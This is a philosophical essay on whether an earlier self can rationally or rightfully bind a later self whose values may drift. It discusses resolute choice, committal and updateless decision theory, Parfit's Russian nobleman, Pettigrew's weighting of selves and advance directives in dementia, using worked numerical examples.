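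The test rules out carrying out a threat that has failed. Suppose you threaten your neighbour with a ruinous lawsuit unless he moves his fence, and he refuses. Suing him would now leave you worse off than if you had never made the threat, so Gauthier thinks you should not sue, even if making the threat was a good gamble.

If Ana's values have drifted, whether the plan passes depends on what would have happened without it. If she would have paid the lawyer, being resolute has saved her $4,000, and the plan passes. If she would have stayed free, the plan passes by her earlier values but fails by her present ones. The toxin drinker doesn't have to choose between earlier and present values, because hers don't change.

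### Blaming the lack of a rope

One defence of the standard theory is that people who follow it sometimes do badly because they can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) calls this the Binding Principle: if a theory of choice gives bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. He draws it from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne.

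In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece affects whether she takes infinitely many, so she is always better off taking the next one. She takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after, say, a hundred pieces and stay in Eden having eaten nearly the whole apple.

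Defenders of the principle say that Eve reasons correctly and that her story merely shows how useful binding is. The principle would also excuse other embarrassing results. Suppose a man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city Death predicted he would choose. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He can reach either city in an hour, but under one standard theory he dithers for another four hours. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and keep walking.

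Meacham rejects the principle because giving someone the power to bind herself changes the case. Even if Eve would do fine with that power, this doesn't help her when she lacks it. Knowing everything would also help, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice just because only people who don't know everything receive it. Meacham accepts that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but some theories do avoid Eve's disaster without it.

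He constructs one, which he calls committal decision theory. It tells an agent to act on the strategy that scored best by her initial beliefs and values. The score of a strategy $S$ is

$$\sum_i c_0(w_i : S)\,u_0(w_i),$$

where $c_0(w_i : S)$ is how likely she initially thought outcome $w_i$ would be if she followed the strategy, and $u_0(w_i)$ is how much she initially valued that outcome. She needn't have made any commitment at the time, and like an updateless agent, she can still respond to what she learns.

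Under this theory, Ana should give the money away even after her values have drifted. But Meacham also offers a version that uses the agent's current values with her best estimate of her initial beliefs, and under that version Ana should buy the kitchen. Both versions save Eve, whose values never change, so her case doesn't help us choose between them. The word "initial" is also awkward, because taken literally it refers to what Ana valued as a small child, well before her notebook.

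Meacham makes a related point about people who expect their values to change. Someone who now cares about happiness, but will later care only about money, can foresee that her way of making decisions will eventually lead her to pursue money. Her present dismay at this doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. By the same reasoning, the earlier Ana can deplore the kitchen without showing that the drifted Ana would be irrational to buy it.

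### A theory of commitment instead

The recent online essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* discusses updateless theories, which tell you to act as you would have chosen in advance to act. It suggests that these theories are really about how to make your future self act irrationally when that would be useful, rather than about which choices are rational. It invites readers to make one "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

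The commitment helps against a blackmailer who can predict you and will threaten you only if he expects you to pay. But it also covers a much harder case. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A predictor, now dead, put a real bomb in the left one if he thought you would take the right, and otherwise left it empty. His predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Before seeing the boxes, you would do well to commit to taking the left one, because it would then almost certainly be empty. But now you can see a bomb in it. Out of loyalty to his past self, the essay's committed character takes the left box anyway and burns to death.

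Described this way, the theory doesn't have to claim that burning to death is rational. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, objected that he cares more about getting the meaning of "rational" right than about making the recommendations palatable. Until someone rules out a theory on which people simply do what is rational at all times, he also doesn't want to concede that they should force their future selves to be irrational. The essay's author answered that rationality might have two parts, one for making decisions and one for keeping commitments, but also thinks the proposal fails because nobody can justify such choices without taking a view about which possible worlds are real.

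Making the commitment may be obviously good, but the toxin puzzle is about whether to keep it, and Dai seems right that the proposal leaves this out. The character in the essay keeps his commitment because he couldn't live with himself if he broke it. Ana, once her values have drifted, may be able to break hers and live with herself quite comfortably.

### Whether a decision can create a reason

Moore denied that deciding to do something changes the reasons for doing it, but Verbeek thinks it can. John Broome takes a middle position, that a decision creates no reason but does require Ulysses either to go home or to give up the decision. That requirement would be little help to the earlier Ana, since a drifted Ana could satisfy it by crossing out a page of her notebook. Verbeek objects that Broome's account doesn't explain why plans resist reconsideration. Verbeek thinks Ulysses can't reopen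 the question just because he now prefers the bar, since he predicted that preference.

Verbeek also gives an example of a decision that does create a reason. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails. Fairness now requires her to give the treat to Jane, but only because of how she had decided to use the coin. The example is convincing, but the reason her decision creates is about fairness to Peter and Jane. If Ana has told nobody about her plan, it is harder to say whom she would be treating unfairly by dropping it.

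In Ulysses's case, Verbeek largely agrees with Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to the advice of a doctor who knows better than the patient. Like Moore's view of decisions as evidence, this comparison doesn't help when Ana's values have drifted and she sees the facts clearly but no longer cares.

Obeying a plan without thinking can also have drawbacks. In *Temporally Extended Practical Rationality and the Ethics of Belief*, Emily Sherwin points out that people forming an intention have to allow for a range of circumstances, which protects them from giving too much weight to whatever is vivid or emotional on the day. When they act, however, they know which circumstances they are in. A theory of practical rationality might require them to stand by the intention without looking at their reasons again. But a responsible believer should respond to evidence, and refusing to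 look at it may be irrational in its own way. Sherwin thinks the dilemma persists and that people manage only by being "imperfectly irrational".

### Managing yourself and governing yourself

Bratman approaches the problem by asking what it takes for a person to govern her own life over time. She has to act from her own standpoint at each stage, and her plans have to connect the stages. Ulysses manages himself successfully, but he doesn't govern himself over time, because the ropes work by preventing him from governing himself while the Sirens sing.

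Cases of willpower make this question hard to answer. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that by evening you will think more would be better. You then have to either act against your judgement that evening or abandon your plan. Either way, it is unclear whether you are governing yourself over time.

Bratman's solution is that you may also care about governing your own life over time. If you care enough, your standpoint at the party includes a reason to keep the resolution, and you can come to judge that one drink is best after all. He doesn't want to rely on simply liking steadfastness, which would be little more than a preference for a tidy mind. Wanting your earlier efforts not to go to waste wouldn't be enough either, because you may not have put any effort into the resolution yet.

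On this account, having made the plan affects what you now have reason to do, so the plan makes a difference and following it isn't irrational. But Bratman allows that other concerns can outweigh self-governance. Once Ana's values have drifted, she has this kind of reason only if she still cares about running her own life over time, and she will act on it only if she cares about that more than the kitchen.

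### Settling for second best

Ana might also accept that she won't be resolute, and so choose a worse option that doesn't require resolve. In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson call this hedging and argue that it is only sometimes justified. It would be best to phone your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but if you know you will say something cruel, you may reasonably send a card instead. But if Pierre has promised to keep a friend's embarrassing secret and expects to let it slip eventually, he can't justify telling it now by saying that this is an especially good moment.

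The phone call is worth making only for its results. You should take your likely failure into account because it makes the good result less probable and would hurt your mother's feelings. Pierre's duty is different because a promise or a rule, like Raz's exclusionary reasons, keeps certain considerations out of the decision altogether. Amusing people wouldn't justify Pierre telling the secret now, and it doesn't become a better reason because he expects to tell it later.

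A rule that someone has given herself can have the same effect. Schwenkler and Bierson imagine an ex-smoker who is about to see an old smoking friend and thinks of bringing good cigarettes in case he lapses. This reasoning would be confused if he had quit by resolving never to smoke, but the cigarettes might be a sensible precaution if he had merely calculated that each one wasn't worth the harm. Even a promise doesn't exclude every other consideration. A recovering gambler could break his promise to attend a party after learning that it would be in a casino, where a relapse might ruin his family.

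Before Ana adopts a rule, she can reasonably hedge by giving the money to health today if her risk of drifting is high enough. Once she has a rule against spending the money on herself, she can't argue in year six that she will probably buy an expensive kitchen eventually and might as well buy a cheap one now.

*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) argues that people should not always plan around predictions about themselves. If you have a 30% chance of developing an illness you can't prevent, you should plan around that chance. But you shouldn't treat your own future choice that way while it is still yours to make. Ana may be unable to stop her values from drifting, but buying the kitchen would still be her decision. The fact that she always expected to buy it is no reason to do so in year ten.

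Predictions can also support a plan. Hieronymi notes that someone may decide to become a whistle-blower partly because she is confident that her resolve will hold. Ana needs the same confidence to turn down the lawyer's trust.

### Which devices depend on the later self

Some ways of settling what you will do in the future don't require persuading anyone. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, imagines a lecturer on intentional action who wants to make sure she spills some ink in tomorrow's class. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk, hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink, or simply decide to spill it.

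Like Ulysses' ropes, the pill works whatever the lecturer thinks tomorrow. So does a delegate who holds Ana's money and won't give it back. The hired killer leaves the lecturer a choice but gives her a new reason to follow the plan, which works only because she wants to live. Likewise, a financial penalty would work on Ana after her values changed if she still cared about money, and she probably would, since she wants a kitchen. Neither the delegate nor the penalty requires Ana to think that the original plan was good.

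A plan in a notebook, a rule about its priority, and an imagined bargain between the people she might have become all depend on her. Ferrero discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to stop. Back at the tables, he finds that his resolution is only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. If he could bind himself by an act of will, he can presumably release himself the same way.

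Ferrero thinks a genuine decision relies on the reasons for it remaining stable. The lecturer can act on her memory of having thought the matter through because the ink will illustrate her point just as well tomorrow. Value drift removes this stability, so Ana is most likely to need a rope or a delegate when her own decision helps her least.

### When the later self claims to know better

Eve and the toxin drinker know what they want throughout, so neither could defend breaking a plan by saying she had since learned what was worth having. Ana could make that defense if she discovered in year nine that she valued preventing wars above both health and nature. She could say that she made the plan to fund whatever she would value on reflection, and that keeping to it would now defeat its purpose.

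A person whose values have drifted may say the same thing just as sincerely. Suppose that in year ten Ana is convinced that she has been neglecting herself and that buying the kitchen is the right choice. Buying it scores 100 if she has learned this and 0 if her values have only drifted. Sticking to her plan and giving to the cause she used to think right scores 0 if she has learned and 100 if she has drifted. She should therefore buy the kitchen only if the chance that she has learned is above 50%.

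When Ana wrote her notebook, she might have given herself a 10% chance of being right if she ever became convinced of this. In year ten she puts the chance at 90%. The earlier and later Ana can agree about every score in the example and still disagree about what to do. Under Meacham's committal theory, she should use the 10%, while under the standard theory she should use the 90%. Her later estimate draws on ten more years of experience, but if she has drifted, the drift may explain her confidence.

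## Does an earlier self have authority over a later one?

Suppose Omar, not Ana, has the $100,000 in year ten, and she asks him for it to buy the kitchen. It no longer matters much whether she would be rational to follow her plan, because he can follow it without her. But he may wonder whether he has the right to refuse. The money was hers, her mind is clear, and the only person who would object to her having it is the younger Ana who wrote the notebook.

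### The nobleman and his wife

The best-known case is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and asks her to. He says his ideals are essential to him, and if he loses them he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". She promises. By middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks her to let him revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

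Most people think that someone of sound mind can always waive a promise made to him, whatever the promise says. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The case is different when the person's judgement is impaired. If a friend makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you can ignore his later pleas because addiction clouds his judgement, and Odysseus's crew can ignore his pleas to be untied for a similar reason.

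The nobleman's wife doesn't think anything has clouded her husband's judgement, so she needs a different reason to refuse. Parfit suggests that she made her promise to the young man she loved and married, who in a sense no longer exists. Her husband can't release her from it, just as nobody can release you from a promise to someone who has died. This argument relies on Parfit's view that a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, which can weaken over the years. He claims only that she could plausibly think the promise still holds, not that she must refuse.

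Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses the same principle against the young man. If one self can't commit another, he had no right to sign away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has presumably changed in twenty years too, so perhaps she is no longer the person who promised. Beck even suggests that the young socialist's "death" made her a widow, in which case she isn't the wife whose consent the document requires. His most serious point is that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to all of him, not just the socialist in him, so he should keep some power to release her.

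One could answer Beck that giving something away is different from promising. A father who sells the family farm leaves his son without a farm, but he doesn't commit the son to anything. Perhaps the young Russian is doing much the same to his later self. But unlike the father, he doesn't yet own what he is giving away. Parfit and Beck also leave out the peasants. If the peasants had heard about the gift and planned their lives around it, they would have a claim to the land whichever self had signed.

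The young man is sure of his ideals. Suppose he has a brother, heir to a neighbouring estate, who signs the same document and gets the same promise from his own wife. The brother is only 60% confident that the peasants should have the land. He thinks there is a 40% chance that keeping the estate whole and running it well would do more good.

### Acting on the values you have now

Perhaps each self should act on the values it has at the time. Parfit discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and strong emotions but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If prudence required equal concern for all his present and future desires, he would have to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative later self. Parfit thinks this requirement is indefensible when the desires depend on ideals, because the young man would have to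 give what he now thinks contemptible the same weight as what he now thinks justified.

Parfit considers someone who expects to grow wiser. He argues that if this person can already predict a particular change and thinks it will be an improvement, he has in effect changed his mind now. The person might equally expect to get worse, like the poets who choose worse and worse poems for each new edition of their *Selected Poems*. In that case he should stand by what he thinks today.

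On this view, the young nobleman is right to sign, and the middle-aged one is just as right to try to get the land back. The view makes binding yourself a reasonable tactic, but it doesn't give you authority over your later self or settle whose side the wife should take.

The brother's present values include his doubts. He hasn't already changed his mind because he can't predict which way he will change, but he can still want to follow the better-informed view. If he acts on his present values, he should ask his wife for a looser promise that lets her consent if he has learned something.

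Parfit also considers that either brother might doubt he is more likely to be right now than at some other time. Parfit replies that the brother could equally doubt that he is more likely to be right than other people. This would lead him to give equal weight to the ideals of everyone he thinks is as likely to be right as he is. The middle-aged nobleman's ideals would then count no more than those of many other people, and he would have no special claim to overrule his younger self.

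### Letting the later self decide

Philosophers and lawyers often say that the power to make promises gives people more control over their lives. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, thinks this is too optimistic. People keep revising their values, so a promise serves their older values at the expense of their newer ones. Someone with limited knowledge ought to keep revising her commitments, and when she changes her mind, it is often because she is still thinking. Other people call her fickle because they see the change in her behaviour but not the reasons that had been building up.

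Hedging promises doesn't help much, because the earlier self chooses the hedges, and a young man without doubts won't choose any. A promise to do something "unless I change my mind" is also worth little to anyone else.

Bagchi thinks some people reasonably prize stability and others prize growth, and each can decide how many promises to make. Contract law has to serve them all, so a liberal state shouldn't enforce a promise just because somebody made it. By that reasoning, a court shouldn't hold the nobleman to his document just because he once wanted to bind himself. Bagchi doesn't conclude, though, that people may drop their promises whenever they like.

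The case for the later self is strongest for the brother, who knew when he signed that he might be wrong and has since had twenty years to find out. It is weaker for the nobleman, who may have learned only that he enjoys owning land. And if a self has authority because it is later, it can lose that authority to a still later self. For example, the nobleman might become a socialist again at seventy and wish his wife had refused.

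Hinchman (2010) gives that third perspective a central role in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, arguing that when you commit yourself to act, you aim at unity with a "twice-future" self, who will look back on both the self who decided and the self who acted. Ulysses easily passes a test of this kind, because he is glad of the ropes once the singing stops. The nobleman passes it only if his ideals return. If they don't, in old age he will agree with his middle-aged self, but only because the same change has affected them both.

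### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, doesn't pick a winner. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, in which only the current self can make decisions. He compares this to a kidnapper's victims who take turns deciding for the whole group. Each of them should consider what the others want when her turn comes. If self $i$ gives option $o$ a score of $U_i(o)$ and has a weight of $\alpha_i$, the whole person's score for it is

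$$V(o)=\sum_i \alpha_i U_i(o),$$

where the weights add up to 1. When she is unsure what an option will lead to, she averages over the possible results using her current beliefs.

Pettigrew's character Aneri has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Her past and present selves score the police at 2 and conservation at 6. If she chose conservation, her later self would still score it at 6, but if she joined the police, she would take on its values and score it at 18. The police has a higher weighted total than conservation if she gives that later self a weight above 25%.

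The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on these weights, though some choices are more reasonable than others. A self gets less weight if it shares fewer memories, beliefs and experiences with the current one, usually because it is further away in time. It also gets less weight if its values on the matter being decided are further from the current self's. Otherwise, he fears, people would too easily abandon their values for ones that are easier to satisfy.

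Suppose the young nobleman scores giving the land away at 100 and keeping it at 0, and his later self will do the reverse. He should sign if that later self has less than half the weight. If the later self would score keeping the land at 300, its weight would have to be below 25%. Pettigrew points out that a self with more extreme values is also more distant and so gets less weight, and he expects the two effects to balance. But the weight has to fall fast enough. If it fell only from 40% to 30% as the score rose from 100 to 300, the nobleman shouldn't sign.

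Twenty years later the older man sets the weights, and closeness now favours him. The young man might still have a claim based on sacrifice. Pettigrew argues that if you have justly benefited from a past self's sacrifices, you owe that self's wishes some weight. Blandine, for example, gave up time with her friends to practise music and study, then suddenly lost interest in music. Her schoolwork has won her a place to study physics, so she should give some weight to what she wanted as a young musician. But giving something up counts as a sacrifice only if the earlier self wasn't trying to get something in return. The young nobleman gave up nothing for his later self and tried to make him poorer.

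In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew says these duties leave "a lot of wiggle room". Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks they leave too much to guide anyone. She criticizes Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who wants to sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity but knows he won't want to give the money away when he retires. Pettigrew says Fernando should sign because his later values are so far from his present ones.

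Burri reverses the case. Fernanda now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will prefer charity when she retires. Judged by closeness, she should commit the money to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew could add a rule giving better values more weight, but then that rule would largely determine the answer. The details of the example matter too. In the 2018 draft of the book, the later Fernando wants to leave the money to his children. In the published version, he wants portraits of himself and his pets, which makes him much easier to overrule.

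Averaging raises a different problem for the brother. Pettigrew assumes that a person's values aren't beliefs about a correct answer, and he accepts that the case for averaging would look different if they were. People don't usually give their past beliefs separate weight, because they assume that their current beliefs already take account of whatever was worth keeping. The brother, like Ana, thinks there is a correct answer and that he might learn it. If he discovers at fifty that the estate does more good when kept whole, he shouldn't give 40% of the weight to the guess he made at twenty-five.

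### Asking how the values changed

The fourth answer is that a later self has authority if he has learned something, but not if he has merely drifted. This would explain why the crew may ignore Ulysses and why nobody should hold Betty to her old indifference to octopuses. It also covers people whose judgement is clear but whose motives have changed.

On this view, the nobleman's wife should ask what changed his mind. If he saw a neighbour give his land away and moneylenders take it from the peasants within five years, she should consent, because the young man would have wanted to know that. If her husband has just grown fond of good dinners, she may refuse. The young man asked her to refuse in both cases, which was more than he had a right to ask.

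The wife often won't know whether her husband has learned something or drifted, so it matters how likely each was from the start. Suppose that if either brother's socialism is a mistake, he will discover this and ask for the land back. If his socialism is right, there is a 25% chance that he will drift and ask anyway. Suppose also that the nobleman was 95% sure of his ideals when he signed. The chance of a request based on learning is then 5%, and the chance of one based on drift is about 24%, so only about 17% of such requests would come from learning. For his brother, who was 60% sure, the chances are 40% and 15%, so about 73% would come from learning. Even if the two husbands make the same speech, the nobleman's wife should start out suspicious and his brother's wife should be inclined to agree.

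This puts numbers on the objection that someone who doesn't know what he values is in no position to overrule a later self who may have found out. But the objection applies only to what he was unsure about. If the brother was certain that he should never gamble the estate away, his doubts about socialism don't stop him from binding himself against that. The 95% is also the nobleman's own estimate, and young socialists sometimes overrate their certainty, so his wife should probably use a lower figure.

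Neither the husband nor the wife is an ideal judge of how he changed, because he wants the land and she misses the young man she married. Many changes are also partly good and partly bad. A landowner of fifty may be too fond of comfort and still know more about farming than he did at twenty-five.

### Margo's directive

Doctors face a version of this dispute when a patient has dementia. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman called Margo, who had the disease but was sociable and seemed to enjoy her days. Suppose that years earlier she had written a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which ordinary antibiotics would probably cure.

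Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, observes that we can consider such a person as she is now or in light of her whole life, and that the two views can conflict about what is good for her. He sides with the whole life. Part of his argument is a distinction between experiential and critical interests, which Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*. Experiential interests are in things we do because we enjoy them, such as golf, and someone who doesn't enjoy golf isn't making a mistake. Critical interests are in things that make our lives worse if we miss them, and Dworkin thinks they generally matter more. Margo's directive expressed her critical interests, and she can no longer revise them because, in his words, she has lost the sense of "a whole life, a past joined to a future". He concluded that doctors should follow the directive. According to *Personhood,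 Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he thought ignoring it would be crueler than following it.

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees, arguing that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten their deaths. She also doubts that healthy people know enough about living with dementia to make such choices well. This is the objection from ignorance again, and it applies even to people who are sure of their ideals. Margo may have been certain that such a life would be worthless to her but wrong about what it would be like.

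Jaworska takes a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, arguing that patients with dementia can still have critical interests. A patient may still value things, and not merely enjoy them, after she has lost track of her life as a whole. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, similarly describes a patient who may form no new values but still cares deeply about certain things. If Margo is like this, her doctors have to compare her earlier values with some that she still holds.

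Parfit's idea of successive selves helps justify the nobleman's wife in refusing, but it would count against Margo's directive. If dementia has replaced her with a new person, the directive is an instruction to let somebody else die. Dworkin avoids this problem because he thinks personal identity survives dementia. But his argument doesn't justify the wife's refusal, because her husband can still think about his life as a whole and has decided that he wants a different one. Dworkin's argument would also be less convincing if Margo, like the brother, had signed without knowing whether she would mind being contentedly demented.

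### Binding other people

If the later nobleman is a different person, the young man didn't bind himself. The political theorist Jon Elster came to have a similar worry about constitutions. People had long described a constitution as a nation's way of restraining itself, and the economist Friedrich Hayek compared it to Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster suggested that voters might use regular elections to protect themselves against their own impulses. He withdrew the suggestion in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he wrote that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". He had treated a society as if it were one large individual. The people who write a constitution may be binding others rather than themselves, and a constitution may not be able to bind anyone.

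Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, thinks Elster conceded too much. Elster, like many others, assumes that a real commitment must be self-imposed. Rothwell calls this the agent-dependent condition and argues that it is a mistake, because people often can't control whether they are committed. On her view, a person could be committed by a constitution written before she was born.

This would weaken Beck's objection. A younger self's signature might commit the older nobleman even if the two count as different people. But if commitments can come from outside oneself, some will be unfair, and the wife still needs a reason to think this one isn't. The peasants' reliance on the gift might be such a reason, but the young man's wish never to change isn't obviously one.

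### When committing creates the value

The objection from ignorance applies only if there is already a right answer to know. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that reasons sometimes don't settle a choice, because neither option is better and they aren't exactly equal either. A person can then commit herself to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. The school-leaver choosing between nursing and law may be in this position. If she is, the objection doesn't apply to her commitment to nursing, because there was no right answer for her to overlook.

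Chang's account is less useful to the brother or to Ana, because they think there is a right answer, and signing a document won't change it. The account also doesn't clearly give an earlier self final authority over a later one. If the school-leaver can create a reason to be a nurse by committing herself to nursing, then at thirty she may be able to commit herself to law, if her other reasons again don't settle the choice.

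Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for trying to acquire a value that one doesn't fully understand yet. For example, a student takes a course in classical music because she hopes to love it, though she keeps falling asleep. She has a real reason to go to the concerts, but only a rough idea of what that reason is, and she expects to understand it better later. On this account, she can make a commitment despite her ignorance, which is a normal part of coming to value something. But the understanding she is aiming at belongs to her later self, so the later self has the authority to say what the course was for.

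That authority belongs to the self she was trying to become, not to just any later self. If she drops the course in week three and takes up video games, she isn't an expert on what she gave up. Similarly, the brother might have signed because he hoped to become someone who cared deeply about the peasants. He has a good claim to change the plan if he spends twenty years working with them and learns that they would rather have schools than land, but not if he spends those years playing cards. The danger is that people could dismiss any later self who disappointed them by saying they had aspired to be somebody else.

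### Effective altruists and value drift

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have debated online whether to bind themselves to altruism in case they later lose interest. One contributor had little trust in their future self's motives. They found it hard to imagine giving up altruism because of better information, but easy to imagine giving it up for status or belonging and justifying it afterwards. Another thought that most people who seem to change their values have only moved into situations where the same drives lead them to act differently.

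Critics replied that a future self will probably be wiser, and that few twenty-year-olds would want to live by what they thought at twelve. But one person who favoured commitment expected to keep believing in helping others while feeling increasingly drawn to spending money at home. This is closer to Ulysses's problem than to the nobleman's, because the earlier and later selves agree about what is right. The earlier self therefore doesn't need much authority to hold the later one to it.

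The first contributor proposed binding only high-level values, such as altruism and a concern for effectiveness, and leaving open which causes to support and how much animals count compared with people. Someone replied that binding yourself requires a high level of trust in your present self as well as distrust of your future self. If you haven't worked out your ethics yet, it may be better to wait, even at a serious risk that you will stop caring about the question before you can answer it.

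The more you bind yourself, the more you need to trust your earlier self. Ana's plan to give to either health or nature is better than leaving herself free only if she follows it and is right about drift more than five times in eight. If she promised the money to health alone, she would also have to be right about the cause, and she is only 60% sure of that. Five in eight isn't a very demanding standard, but nobody can know in advance whether she meets it.
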